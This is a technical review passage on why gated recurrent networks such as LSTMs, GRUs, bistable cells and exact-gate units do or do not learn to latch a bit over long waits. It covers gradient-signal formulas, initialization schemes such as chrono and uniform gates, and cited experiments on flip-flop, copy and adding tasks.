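Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients*, describe these problems as the main principle behind most improvements to recurrent networks and their training. Rehmer and Kroll doubt that this explains why gated units work. They note that a forget gate multiplies the state by a number below 1, which makes the gradient vanish, yet earlier studies found the gate essential to the LSTM's performance. In one comparison, a version with only the forget gate outperformed the full LSTM.

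Rehmer and Kroll are right that the forget gate shortens the memory of the 1997 cell, but this doesn't mean the gradient vanishes as fast as in an ungated network. Although they knew of no work showing a slower decay, the calculation above shows that the gradient decays far more slowly in a unit that is already latched. Their objection is stronger early in training, before the gate has saturated.

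Rehmer and Kroll's own explanation is that near a bifurcation, a tiny change in a weight can completely change where the state ends up, so the loss can be extremely steep. They computed the gradient of a one-unit ungated network over a grid of weights and biases, and found that it was large along the bifurcation boundaries and small elsewhere. In their example, training starts at a recurrent weight of 1.02, just past the boundary at 1, and the best weight is about 0.53. They argue that an optimiser that hits such a boundary takes an oversized step into a flat region and needs many more steps to return.

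Ungated networks often start near these boundaries. When Rehmer and Kroll drew the recurrent weights of two-unit networks from a standard normal distribution, about 66% of the networks without biases fell outside the region with a single, globally stable state. With a gate, the boundaries at which oscillations begin are far from the usual starting weights. On this account, gated networks are easier to train because their behaviour rarely changes suddenly during training.

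The large gradients can also be controlled without a gate. In *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013) proposed clipping, which limits the length of the gradient before each update. If oversized steps were the main problem, clipping should remove much of the gate's advantage. But clipping can't restore a vanished signal, and they proposed a separate constraint for that.

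The explanation also has a weakness specific to latches. Rehmer and Kroll had in mind models of physical systems, most of which settle into one state. A latch needs two stable states to store a bit, so a unit that starts with a recurrent weight below 1 has to cross the boundary at 1 to become one, and the gate doesn't move that boundary.

But the gate does change how abrupt the crossing looks during training. Start a unit at 0.1, let it run for 100 steps without input, and compare recurrent weights on either side of the boundary:

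| Gate | Final state at w = 0.9 | Final state at w = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| none (z = 0) | 0.000 | 0.50 |
| logit 8 | 0.0997 | 0.1003 |

Without a gate, the change in weight determines whether the unit remembers anything. With the gate, the state has barely begun to move when the sequence ends, so the loss hardly changes. Rehmer and Kroll's conclusion can therefore hold for a latch too, because the gate slows the unit, even though it doesn't move the boundary. But the slowness also means that training on 100-step sequences does very little to push the weight above 1 and form the two stable states.

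The same factor, 1 − z, preserves the error signal and softens the bifurcation. We therefore cannot tell which explanation is right from the fact that gated networks train better than ungated ones. A more informative test would be to train ungated networks with gradient clipping and starting weights far from any boundary, then lengthen the wait. If they still failed at long waits, the vanishing error signal would be the more likely cause.

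Ungated networks do well in short tests, as Ger and Barak and the 2019 survey of trained networks found on the pulse task. Writes in the survey's task come close together, and the loss counts the output at every step, so an error signal reaches each write from the next step onwards. Under the gradient argument, gates should have a clear advantage only when the network must wait a long time and the loss does not count its output during the wait.

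### The flip-flop language experiment

The most striking training result for a gated network comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared an LSTM with Transformers. Each 512-symbol training string contained 256 instructions, most of which were "ignore" instructions.

| | LSTM | Main Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 6 |
| Width | 128 | 512 |
| Parameters | 133,000 | 19 million |
| Training steps, 16 strings each | 500 | 10,000 |
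| Training strings | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| Training runs | 100 | 500 |
| Errors on rarer strings | none in any run | occasional, varying between runs |

They tested every network on two kinds of string that are rare in the training data. In the sparse set, 98% of instructions were ignores, and 100,000 strings contained 353,875 reads. In the dense set, 10% were ignores, and 3,000 strings contained 345,781 reads. The sparse strings mainly test holding a bit and ignoring distractors, while the dense ones test overwriting, because nearly every second instruction is a write.

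The LSTM made no errors on either set in any of its 100 runs. In smaller experiments, LSTMs with up to four layers and widths up to 8,192 also made none, so the result doesn't depend on one particular size.

The sparse test is much harder than the training data because its reads often come long after the latest write. The definition of the task implies that the 8,000 training strings together contain, on average, only three or four reads that come more than 100 instructions after the latest write. In the sparse test, about a quarter of all reads come that late. The rule the LSTM learned for keeping the bit evidently carried over to gaps that were very rare in training.

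Nearly all the Transformers that converged also scored perfectly on ordinary strings and made errors only on the rarer ones. The error rate varied with the random starting weights and the order of the training data, and even between points in a single run. Liu and colleagues call these errors attention glitches. A Transformer keeps no running copy of the bit, so at each read it has to find the latest write among all the earlier positions. Its attention weights can spread too thinly over those positions as the string grows, or concentrate on the wrong one.

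Across more than 10,000 trained Transformers, changes to size, regularisation and position encoding reduced errors, some by orders of magnitude, but none eliminated them reliably. Training on a mixture that included the sparse and dense strings helped most, but only 6 of 25 runs trained this way had no errors.

This is very good evidence that an LSTM learns the flip-flop language more easily than the Transformers in this experiment. It is much weaker evidence about gates, because the comparison included no ungated recurrent network, and Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to recurrence, not gating. Training an ungated recurrent network on the same 8,000 strings would show how much of the advantage comes from the gates.

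A perfect score also doesn't show that the LSTM learned a latch for waits of any length. The test strings were no longer than the training strings, so a bit never had to last more than about 510 symbols. A leaky cell might pass this test, since a forget-gate logit of only 5 leaves about 3% of the value after 510 symbols. Liu and colleagues similarly caution that recurrent models may fail at extremely long dependencies.

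### Newer models on the same task

Later work has mostly added proofs about new architectures, and independent repetitions of the 100 LSTM runs are hard to find. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (April 2026) still cites the 2023 experiment for the Transformers' failures, and contrasts Transformers with state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks that can model the task exactly at finite precision.

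The proof comes from Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*. In these models, each layer updates its state by

```
h(t) = A(x(t)) ⊙ h(t−1) + B(x(t))
```

The gate A and the increment B depend on the layer's input but not on its old state. Two layers are enough for the flip-flop language at any length. The first layer stores the latest instruction, with its gate at 0 when an instruction arrives and at 1 when a bit arrives. The second layer therefore receives the instruction that came before the current bit. If that instruction was a write, the second layer's gate is 0 and the layer stores the bit. Otherwise, the gate is 1 and the layer keeps its old value.

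This layer latches through its gate alone, with no feedback through a candidate. While the gate A is 1, every state is a fixed point. The derivative from one state to the next is exactly A, so the product of gates is the full derivative across time steps within the layer. The proof allows A to be any smooth function, but a sigmoid gate reaches 1 only through rounding, so a trained model may still leak.

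Because a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training finds them, Sarrof and colleagues also trained Mamba, a recent state-space model. They report that the results support their predicted advantage over Transformers on this class of problems. The advantage doesn't extend to all discrete memory. They proved that models with non-negative gates, including Mamba, cannot track whether a string of arbitrary length contains an even or odd number of 1s. That task also needs only one bit of memory, but each 1 must reverse the stored value instead of replacing it.

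The GRU has a relative of the same kind, the minGRU, whose update gate and candidate don't depend on the old state. In *mGRADE*, Torchet, Metzner and colleagues (2025) put a convolution, which combines a few recent inputs, in front of such a unit and proved that a single layer can model the flip-flop language. They contrast this with linear recurrent models with fixed decay rates, which cannot model it. The contrast supports computed gates over fixed decay rates, but it doesn't cover ungated tanh networks, which can be bistable.

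Transformers can also solve the flip-flop task in principle. *PaTH Attention* (2025) describes a Transformer whose position encoding depends on the symbols between two positions. For any length n, a two-layer version can solve the task with an error rate below 1/n¹⁰⁰. Its numerical precision must grow with the logarithm of n, whereas the state-space proof needs only a fixed precision for all lengths. The gap that Liu and colleagues measured is therefore specific to the Transformers they trained, and a different attention mechanism might close it.

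### How easy the latch is in absolute terms

Training for 500 steps on 8,000 strings is very little for a neural network. The LSTM's data was also favourable, because about half of the roughly 211,000 scored reads in its training strings came within seven instructions of the latest write. The network could learn to store a bit over short waits and then only had to extend the same behaviour to longer ones. Bengio and colleagues had already found in 1994 that training on short sequences first "helps a lot", but they designed their main tests for problems that have no short version.

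In such problems the gate removes only part of the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues described a network with two parts, one that detects an event and one that stores it. Until the storing part can hold a bit, the detector barely affects the final answer and receives almost no error signal. Once the storing part latches robustly, the error signal vanishes going back through the attractor, and the detector still learns nothing.

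A saturated gate solves only the second half of this problem, by letting 76% of the signal survive 1,000 steps of robust storage. At a gate logit of 1, a common starting value, less than 10⁻¹¹ of the signal survives 100 steps, so the detector can learn from a long wait only after something else has raised the gate. Accordingly, Torchet and colleagues still list very long dependencies among the things GRUs and LSTMs struggle to learn.

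## The case that saturation makes the latch hard to learn

Defenders and critics of gating agree that a network needs gates near 1 to hold a value over many time steps. Gu and colleagues argue that such gates also make the memory hard to learn, because the gradient used to adjust a gate value f is multiplied by the sigmoid's slope, f(1 − f). At a logit of 8, the slope is about 746 times smaller than at a logit of 0, and they conclude that beyond some threshold "learning effectively stops".

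They also attribute the difficulty to the usual initial values. With a bias of 0, most forget gates start near 0.5, which gives a time constant of about two steps, so training must move the gates a long way before the network can hold a value.

### Learning how long to hold

The slope describes what the logit does to the gate at a single step. A gate's bias acts at every step of the wait, and its effects add up. Suppose the candidate is 0 and the gate has the same logit b for T steps. The unit then retains a fraction z^T of its value, and this fraction changes with b at the rate

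```
d(z^T)/db = T · z^(T−1) · z(1 − z) = T · z^T · (1 − z)
```

The factor 1 − z comes from the sigmoid's slope and shrinks as the gate saturates. The factor T counteracts this shrinkage. The rate is highest at b = ln T, where the time constant is T + 1 steps. For long waits, this maximum rate is close to 1/e, or 0.37.

| Gate logit b | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 4 × 10⁻²⁹ | 5 × 10⁻²⁹⁹ |
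| 1 | 0.12 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹³⁴ |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.34 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 | 0.043 |

For a wait of 1,000 steps, a gate at a logit of 8 gets about two thirds of the strongest possible signal, although its slope is only 0.0003. A gate at a logit of 1 gets none, because its signal of 2 × 10⁻¹³⁴ is far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic and rounds to 0.

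Too much saturation does much less harm here than too little. Above the best logit, the signal falls by a factor of at most 2.7 each time the logit rises by 1. It gets very small only when the gate already holds a value for much longer than the task requires. At a logit of 10 and a wait of ten steps, for example, the unit keeps 99.95% of its value, so training has almost nothing left to improve.

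### Learning when to write

The slope argument is much stronger for writing. To store a value, the gate has to drop at one particular step. Suppose an input line is 1 at that step and 0 at all others, and its weight into the gate logit starts at 0. Changing this weight affects the gate only once, so the factor T disappears. If the unit is empty, the candidate at that step is 1 and T steps of holding follow, the weight changes the final state at a rate of size

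```
z(1 − z) · z^T
```

The signal for writing is smaller than the signal for holding by a factor of T/z, or about T for a gate near 1. With a wait of 1,000 steps, its maximum is 0.00037, again at a logit of about 6.9. Lowering the logit would make the gate more sensitive at the write step, but the unit would then lose the value before the end of the wait. An untrained gate uses the same logit for writing and holding, so the logit that preserves the error signal also makes the gate slow to open.

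The optimiser can compensate for part of this. Gu and colleagues used Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a consistently small gradient doesn't by itself make the weight move slowly. But Adam can't recover a weak signal buried in larger random fluctuations. Large changes also still take many updates. At a learning rate of 0.001, Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.001 per update, so a bias acting alone would need about 13,000 updates to move a gate's pre-activation from 8, where it holds, to −5, where it writes.

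### The refine gate and uniform starting values

Gu and colleagues changed both the gate and its starting value. Their refine gate is a second sigmoid gate, here called s, that adjusts the forget gate f and produces an effective gate g:

```
g = s · (1 − (1 − f)²) + (1 − s) · f²
```

The LSTM then uses g in place of f, and 1 − g in place of the input gate. When s is 0.5, g equals f. If f is 0.9, setting s to 1 raises g to 0.99, and setting s to 0 lowers g to 0.81. The refine gate can therefore change the time constant from 10 steps to anything between about 5 and 100 without changing f. In general, it can roughly halve a long time constant or square it.

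"Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks" presents the refine gate as a way to keep gradients from vanishing near saturation, but its effect on the slope is modest. The paper's formulas imply that, when the effective gate g is close to 1, its slope with respect to the two logits together is at most about twice that of an ordinary gate with the same value. For example, when the original gate f is 0.9 and the refine gate s is 1, g is 0.99 and the slope is 0.018, compared with 0.0099 for an ordinary gate.

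The shorter distance probably matters more. An ordinary gate needs a logit of 6 to reach 0.9975, while the refined gate reaches it with both logits at about 3.5. From there, raising both logits by 1 divides the gap between the refined gate's value and 1 by about seven, compared with 2.7 for the same increase in the ordinary gate's logit.

Uniform gate initialization addresses the start of training by drawing each forget gate's initial value uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting the bias to match. The chance that a unit starts with a time constant longer than D steps is then about 1/D. Gu and colleagues avoid the extreme ends of the range, so only one or two units in a layer of 256 start with a time constant above 100 steps. Still, an error signal can pass through those few units across a long wait.

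### The copy and adding experiments

The copy task tests discrete memory by having a network read ten random digits from 1 to 8, then a long run of zeros, and then reproduce the digits in order. Gu and colleagues used sequences of length 500 and single-layer LSTMs with 256 units, and ran each variant from three random seeds. They combined four sets of starting values with two kinds of additional gate. One set, called cumax, spreads the gate values in increasing order across the units. One kind of additional gate, the master gate, comes from an earlier design that also adjusts the forget gate.

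| Starting gate values | No additional gate | Refine gate | Master gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| forget bias of 1 | no progress | no progress | not tested |
| Tallec and Ollivier's biases | solved | not tested | not tested |
| uniform | slow progress | solved | no progress |
| cumax | solved | solved | no progress |

The refine gate alone failed, as the hold formula predicts. With a forget bias of 1 and a wait of 500 steps, the signal is about 10⁻⁶⁶, too small for doubling the gate's slope to help. With Tallec and Ollivier's biases, most units start in saturation, yet networks with ordinary sigmoid gates solved the task. Starting in saturation evidently doesn't prevent learning when the main difficulty is a long wait.

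On the adding task, the network reads 2,000 random numbers and must output the sum of the two that are marked. Every variant except the standard LSTM eventually solved it, and those with refine gates were the fastest. This task is less relevant to a latch because the stored values are real numbers.

Gu and colleagues also compared the forget gates before and after training on the copy task. The standard LSTM's gates never reached large enough values. Tallec and Ollivier's biases gave extreme values at the start, and training barely changed them. With uniform starting values alone, training also hardly changed the distribution, but adding the refine gate let the network learn values close to 1.

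Gu and colleagues attribute the unchanged uniform distribution to saturation, but that explanation is doubtful for most of the units. Over 500 steps, the hold formula gives a signal of 0.03 for a gate at 0.99 and 7 × 10⁻²² for a gate at 0.9. Most gates in that network would therefore get almost no signal along the cell's direct path because they are not saturated enough. The contrast between the two networks with uniform starting values is better evidence, since they began from the same distribution and only the one with the refine gate learned extreme values. The refine gate also ties the input gate to g, though Gu and colleagues found that tying the gates made a negligible difference in their experiments.

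In a reinforcement learning test, an agent sees a coloured cue, collects apples as a distraction, and must later choose the matching colour. Episodes in one version last between 450 and 600 steps. The LSTM with both changes was the only one that came close to the best possible score in both versions of the task. Remembering one of a few colours is closer to a latch than adding numbers is, but the agent also has to learn to recognise the cue from pixels.

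### Starting from too much saturation

Gu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, starting the effective forget gates too close to 1, at about σ(6), or 0.9975. They trained LSTMs with 64 units on the adding task with 500 numbers. The LSTM with refine gates solved it, while the standard LSTM was still stuck after 10,000 updates. After training, the shortest time constant in the network with refine gates was less than a tenth of the shortest in the standard one.

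A gate at σ(6) has a time constant of about 400 steps, so these networks could already hold a value for most of the sequence. They still had to learn to write the two marked numbers to memory and ignore the others. The result therefore supports the slope argument as it applies to learning when to write, which is where the argument is strongest.

The low learning rate of 0.0001 may exaggerate the effect. If the test used Adam, as the main copy and adding runs did, each bias could move by only about 1 over 10,000 updates. Gu and colleagues' program gave each gate two bias terms, which together could lower the logit from 6 to about 4. Changes in the other weights could lower it further, but the standard gate had little time to leave saturation. A longer run would show whether the gate was stuck or just learning slowly.

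### The bistable recurrent cell

Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2021), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, changed the feedback instead of the gate. In their cell, each unit's candidate depends on that unit's own old state and on no other unit's:

```
a(t) = 1 + tanh( Ua x(t) + wa ⊙ h(t−1) )
z(t) = σ( Uz x(t) + wz ⊙ h(t−1) )
h(t) = z(t) ⊙ h(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) ⊙ tanh( Uh x(t) + a(t) ⊙ h(t−1) )
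```

The feedback strength a lies between 0 and 2. As in the ungated neuron, the unit is bistable when a is above 1, so the network can turn bistability on and off as it processes the input. In a second version, the recurrently modulated cell, a and z also depend on the states of the other units in the layer.

Vecoven and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 128 units from three seeds on the copy-first-input task. The network reads a stream of random numbers and must output the first one at the end. The inputs have a variance of 1, so always answering 0 gives a mean squared error of about 1.

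| Length in steps | GRU | LSTM | Bistable cell | Recurrently modulated cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 50 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.082 | 0.002 |
| 300 | 0.876 | 1.002 | 0.086 | 0.010 |
| 600 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.099 | 0.009 |

The 2020 preprint of the same paper gives different figures, for two layers of 100 units. At 50 steps, the GRU had an error of 0.0004 and the LSTM had an error of 0.99, the reverse of the published result. At 600 steps, the GRU's error was 0.99 and the recurrently modulated cell's was 0.0005. The two versions agree at 600 steps, but the ranking of the GRU and LSTM at 50 steps depends on details of the set-up, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from it.

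The stored value is a real number, so this isn't a pure test of a latch. A layer of bistable units can store it approximately by splitting it into bits, and an error of 0.009 is about what the best four-bit rounding (16 levels) would give. Limited precision does not explain the GRU's failure, though. A network that stored only the sign of the first number could bring the error down to 0.36, but the GRU's error stayed near 1 at 600 steps, so it had not learned to store even one bit.

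The Legendre Memory Unit also succeeded without bistability. Its memory is a fixed linear system, and its error of 0.002 at 600 steps was lower than that of either bistable cell in the published comparison.

### Why the bistable cell learns the long wait

Vecoven and colleagues attribute the cell's advantage to bistability, but the cell also has an advantage before it becomes bistable. When the input to the tanh in the formula for a is 0, a is exactly 1, which is the boundary between having one stable state and having two. At this value the feedback almost cancels the leak, so the error signal fades slowly even with an unsaturated gate. For a unit that starts at 0.5 with z = 0.5 and no input, about 0.3% of the signal is left after 600 steps. In a GRU unit with the same z, a reset gate of 0.5 and a recurrent weight of 1, about 10⁻⁷⁵ of the signal is left. Random inputs weaken the bistable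 cell's signal further, because they push the tanh towards its flat ends.

A second experiment suggests that the GRU's difficulty is in starting to learn. The network had to recall five marked numbers from a stream of 400 steps. When the marks could fall almost anywhere, the GRU's error was 0.001. When Vecoven and colleagues kept the last 200 steps free of marks, the GRU's error rose to 0.995, while the recurrently modulated cell's was 0.071. The GRU had therefore learned to hold numbers for hundreds of steps, but only when some of its training examples had short waits. The preprint also reports that a GRU trained on randomly placed inputs reached an error of about 0.04 on the 600-step test. These results fit the hold formula, under which an unsaturated gate gets a usable signal from short waits and none from long ones. The LSTM's perfect score on the flip-flop language also came from training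 data with many short waits.

The test closest to discrete memory used images of handwritten digits. The network read each image line by line with its pixels shuffled, followed by 472 blank lines, and then had to classify the digit, so it could succeed by storing one of ten values. The recurrently modulated cell classified 97% of the images correctly. The GRU averaged 59% and the LSTM 56%, with standard deviations of 39 and 33 percentage points over three seeds. With only 72 blank lines, all of them scored about 97%. With 472, some standard networks evidently did far better than others, so training was unreliable but sometimes worked.

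Vecoven and colleagues also examined a four-layer network of recurrently modulated cells as it read one sequence with five marked numbers. The share of bistable units in the second and third layers tended to grow as the marked numbers arrived. In the third layer, the average update gate also rose, but it dropped sharply at each marked number. The network seems to have learned to lower its update gate to write a number, and to hold it by combining slower updates with feedback. But this is only one example, and they did not remove either mechanism to measure its contribution.

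### Whether the reset gate rules out bistability

Vecoven and colleagues motivate their cell by claiming that a GRU's reset gate doesn't allow bistability because it stays below 1. They compare the reset gate directly with their cell's feedback strength a. But in a GRU, the old state is also multiplied by the recurrent weight, which can exceed 1. If the reset gate is 0.5 and the recurrent weight is 3, the product is 1.5, above the threshold of 1 for bistability.

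The claim is more accurate for untrained networks. A GRU unit with a recurrent weight of 1 cannot reach this threshold at any reset gate value, which is consistent with the single end state that Lambrechts and colleagues usually found before training. The bistable cell can be bistable from the start, whereas a GRU first has to learn a large enough recurrent weight.

*Parallelizable memory recurrent units* (De Geeter, Lambrechts and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, makes a narrower claim. It lists two kinds of network as limited to one stable state: networks with linear recurrence, and gated networks whose gates do not depend on the previous state and never retain it perfectly. The GRU belongs to neither group. The limit holds for the second group only if the candidate state is also independent of the previous state, since a tanh unit with a constant gate and strong feedback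 has two stable states.

### Successors with an exact gate

A more drastic answer to saturation is a gate that takes only the values 0 and 1. Gu and colleagues mention earlier attempts to train such gates by adding randomness, and warn of biased gradient estimates and unstable training. De Geeter and colleagues instead designed a unit without randomness, the bistable memory recurrent unit:

```
z(t) = 1 if |k(t)| < β(t), otherwise 0
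h(t) = z(t) h(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) · α · sign(k(t))
```

The candidate k and the threshold β depend only on the present input, and α is a learned constant. A candidate below the threshold in magnitude leaves the state exactly as it was, while one above it sets the state to +α or −α. Unlike the bistable recurrent cell, this unit keeps its two values without feedback through a candidate.

The step function that sets the gate has a slope of 0 almost everywhere, so ordinary training cannot adjust the gate. De Geeter and colleagues use a surrogate gradient, which keeps the exact step in the forward pass but replaces its slope with that of a smooth function in the backward pass. Depending on a setting, the surrogate slope is either constant or falls with the square of the distance from the threshold. A sigmoid's slope falls exponentially with that distance, so the surrogate provides a usable training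 signal much farther from the threshold.

In the copy-first-input task, a flag marks the number the network must keep. Two-layer networks of the new unit learned waits of 100 and 300 steps with errors that rounded to 0.00. Two-layer networks of the Linear Recurrent Unit, which is linear and has fading memory, learned the 100-step version but had an error of 0.99 at 300 steps. Networks of the new unit trained on 100 steps stayed accurate for up to 100,000 steps if the later inputs were small. Larger random inputs sometimes crossed the threshold and overwrote the memory, so the networks had learned to hold a number reliably but had an imperfect rule for when to write one.

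An exact gate also has a learning problem. The derivative of the new state with respect to the old one is 1 during a hold and 0 during a write, so each write cuts off the error signal from everything before it. This is right when the overwrite is correct, because the old value no longer matters. But Brandoit, Fyon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving the Performance and Learning Stability of Parallelizable RNNs* that it does harm early in training, when the gate has not yet learned when to hold. If an untrained gate writes at a random 1% of steps, the chance that the signal reaches back across 784 steps is about 0.04%. So even without a leak, the gate still needs to start out favouring holding.

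Their remedy is to keep a fraction ε of the old state during a write:

```
h(t) = z(t) h(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) · ( α · sign(k(t)) + ε h(t−1) )
```

At ε = 1, the derivative is 1 at every step. Brandoit and colleagues trained single-layer networks with 32 units to classify images of handwritten digits, reading one pixel at a time. Raising ε from 0 to 1 increased average accuracy over five seeds from about 30% to 96%. The states still held exactly between writes, so the gain came from better training rather than better holding.

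But a unit with ε = 1 is no longer a latch. It adds α or −α at each write, so it counts writes, like an LSTM cell whose forget gate never drops. The change that lets the error signal through also stops the unit from overwriting its state in one step. Brandoit and colleagues also describe lowering ε to 0 during training, so that the finished network has the original overwriting units.

The adding unit remembers a single early value well. With only four state units, it identified which of 15 classes came first with 100% accuracy at every length tested. The Linear Recurrent Unit and the minGRU failed entirely on a 10,000-step version of copy-first-input. Brandoit and colleagues say these two cells' dynamics rule out perfect retention, which is true of a sigmoid gate in exact arithmetic. But a minGRU gate at a logit of 12 would keep 94% of a value over 10,000 steps, so the leak alone does not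 explain the minGRU's failure. Difficulty in training is a likelier cause. Neither successor paper includes an ordinary GRU or LSTM in these memory tests, so they don't show how much an exact gate improves on a well-initialised saturated one.

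## What decides whether training finds the latch

LSTMs learned the flip-flop language without error, but in the bistable-cell experiments they could not retain one number for 300 steps. The cell is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the tasks, the starting weights or both.

### Two memory tasks compared

The flip-flop language of Liu and colleagues and the copy-first-input task, in the version that Lambrechts and colleagues used, differ in several ways at once:

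| | Flip-flop language | Copy-first-input |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value | one bit | a real number |
| Cue to store it | a write instruction | none |
| Wait | varies from read to read | always the full sequence |
| Scored outputs | about 26 per string | one, at the end |
| Overwrites | about 26 per string | none |
| Training data | 8,000 strings, seen once | 40,000 sequences, seen 50 times |

When 80% of instructions are ignores, one in ten is a write, so the latest write is on average about ten instructions before a read. Each instruction takes two symbols, so the network has to hold the bit for about 19 steps. One read in ten comes directly after a write. The string also contains the correct bit after every read, so a network that refreshes its memory from earlier reads has to hold the bit for only five instructions on average.

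These short waits matter most at the start of training. For a gate that starts at a logit of 1, the hold signal T·z^T·(1 − z), averaged over the waits in the flip-flop strings, is about 0.11. A fixed wait of 19 steps would give 0.013, because most of the signal comes from waits shorter than the average. In copy-first-input, the signal is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ for sequences of 50 steps and below 10⁻⁷⁸ for 600 steps. On this account, short waits raise the gate value enough for the network to learn longer ones, and a task with a fixed long wait has no short waits to learn from first.

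Each of the other differences could also explain the failure, and a separate experiment could test each one:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The wait never varies | Draw the length of copy-first-input at random from 1 to 600, but test at 600 | Standard cells succeed |
| The value is a real number | Make every input +1 or −1, with the length fixed | Standard cells succeed |
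| Nothing marks the value | Add a flag to the first input, with the length fixed | Standard cells succeed |
| Too few outputs count | Score only the last read of each flip-flop string | The LSTM fails or learns much more slowly |

One way to test the last explanation is to score only one read per flip-flop string, which reduces the number of scores but leaves the spread of waits almost unchanged. Requiring copy-first-input networks to output the first number at every step would be a poor test, because it would add scores but also create short waits.

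Existing results count against three of the explanations. Copy-first-input training scored about two million outputs, about ten times as many as the LSTM's flip-flop training, so the total number of scores can't be the reason. Even with a flag, the GRU failed in the bistable-cell experiments when the last 200 steps contained no marked numbers. Storing discrete values doesn't guarantee success, since LSTMs with a forget bias of 1 made no progress copying ten digits across a fixed wait of 500 steps.

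Tallec and Ollivier ran the closest test of the remaining explanation. They trained the same 128-unit LSTM on two versions of that copy task, one with a fixed wait of 500 steps and one with a random wait between 1 and 500 steps. Both versions used the same symbols, signal to begin copying and scoring at the end. With the standard forget bias of 1, the LSTM did badly on the fixed version and well on the variable one.

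The variable version also halves the average wait, but this alone would hardly help. At a logit of 1, the hold signal is below 10⁻³¹ for a fixed wait of 250 steps but averages about 0.005 for random waits of up to 500. The hold signal doesn't fully explain the training results. When the longest wait rose to 1,000 steps, the average signal at the start of training only halved, yet the standard LSTM fell far behind one with better starting biases.

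### The forget-gate bias and chrono initialization

The usual remedy for early forgetting is to start the forget gate with a positive bias. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) traces the advice to use a constant such as 1 to experiments published in 2015, and Tallec and Ollivier cite advice to use 1 or 2. Biases of 1 and 2 give time constants of 3.7 and 8.4 steps. Tallec and Ollivier argue that such values work for medium waits but fail for long ones.

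They derived a replacement from their time-warping argument, in which a network that takes in its input at speed g forgets over about 1/g steps. A network whose task involves waits between T_min and T_max steps should therefore have values of g between 1/T_max and 1/T_min. When the inputs and states average about zero, a gate stays near the sigmoid of its bias, so the desired g fixes the bias. In an LSTM, the forget gate corresponds to 1 − g and the input gate to g, which gives the two biases opposite signs. The resulting rule, chrono initialization, is:

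```
LSTM:   b_f = ln u,  with u drawn uniformly from 1 to T_max − 1
        b_i = −b_f
GRU:    b_z = ln( T − 1 ),  with T drawn uniformly from T_min to T_max
```

These are only starting values. Tallec and Ollivier left the gates free to change because a rare event may require an abrupt change of speed.

For a delay of 1,000 steps, with T_max = 1,000, the cells of an LSTM start like this:

| Cell | Forget bias | Forget gate | Input gate | Time constant | Left after 1,000 steps |
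|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard, bias 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 10⁻¹³⁶ |
| chrono, u = 101 | 4.62 | 0.9902 | 0.0098 | 102 | 0.00005 |
| chrono, u = 500 (median) | 6.21 | 0.9980 | 0.0020 | 501 | 0.14 |
| chrono, u = 999 (highest) | 6.91 | 0.9990 | 0.0010 | 1,000 | 0.37 |

The median cell keeps 14% of its content across the delay, enough for a usable error signal. For the fixed copy task, Tallec and Ollivier set T_max to 1.5 times the delay, which would raise this share to 26%. But the input gate is nearly closed, so a single input changes an empty cell by at most 0.002. Before training, the cell holds roughly a running average of its last 500 candidates, and it still has to learn to open its input gate for the value it must store.

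Tallec and Ollivier compared LSTMs that differed only in these biases:

| Task | Forget bias of 1 | Chrono initialization |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, fixed wait of 500 or 2,000 | far behind | passes the best score possible without memory |
| Copy, random wait up to 500 | good | good |
| Copy, random wait up to 1,000 | far behind | much better |
| Adding, 750 steps | learns slowly | learns about seven times faster |
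| Handwritten digits, pixels shuffled | 95.4% correct | 96.3% correct |
| Next character in Wikipedia text | 1.38 bits per character | 1.37 bits per character |

The gain is large when the wait is long but small when most waits are short. The experiment on Wikipedia text used a T_max of only 8, so the two sets of starting biases were similar.

The rule depends on knowing the delay in advance. Gu and colleagues point out that Tallec and Ollivier chose values of T_max from 8 to 2,000 for different tasks, and that a poor choice severely overemphasizes long delays. Tallec and Ollivier offer a version without T_max, which draws T with probability proportional to 1/(T ln²(T + 1)). About 4% of the cells then start with a time constant above 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1% when the gate values are uniform between 0 and 1.

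Chrono initialization slows the leak without giving the network extra stable states. According to *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, the critical strength of an LSTM's random recurrent weights is 2 when the output-gate bias is 0, regardless of the range of time constants chrono sets. The condition for a single LSTM cell to be bistable, i·o·u > 1 − f, gives the same number. Chrono ties the input gate i to 1 − f, so the two cancel, and an output gate o of 0.5 leaves u > 2.

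### Warming up the network before training

Lambrechts and colleagues introduced warm-up, which aims to create stable states directly. Before the network trains on the task, gradient descent adjusts its weights so that different input sequences lead to different end states.

Their measure of success, variability amongst attractors, is the number of distinct end states divided by the number of states in the batch. It is calculated by giving each state a value of 1 divided by the number of states that share its end state, then averaging these values. For a batch of 200 states, the measure is 1/200 if all of them end in one place, 2/200 if there are two end states, and 1 if every end state is different.

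Gradient descent cannot raise this number because whether two end states count as the same is a yes-or-no comparison with no useful slope. Lambrechts and colleagues replace it with a smooth score for each pair, which simplifies to:

```
score = min( 1, ε / d )
```

d is the distance between the two end states after each passes through a tanh, and ε is 0.0001. Pushing the states apart lowers the score and raises the measure. The warm-up takes 100 gradient steps, with a target of 0.95 for every layer. The run from each state has a random length, and the maximum length grows to 200 steps during warm-up.

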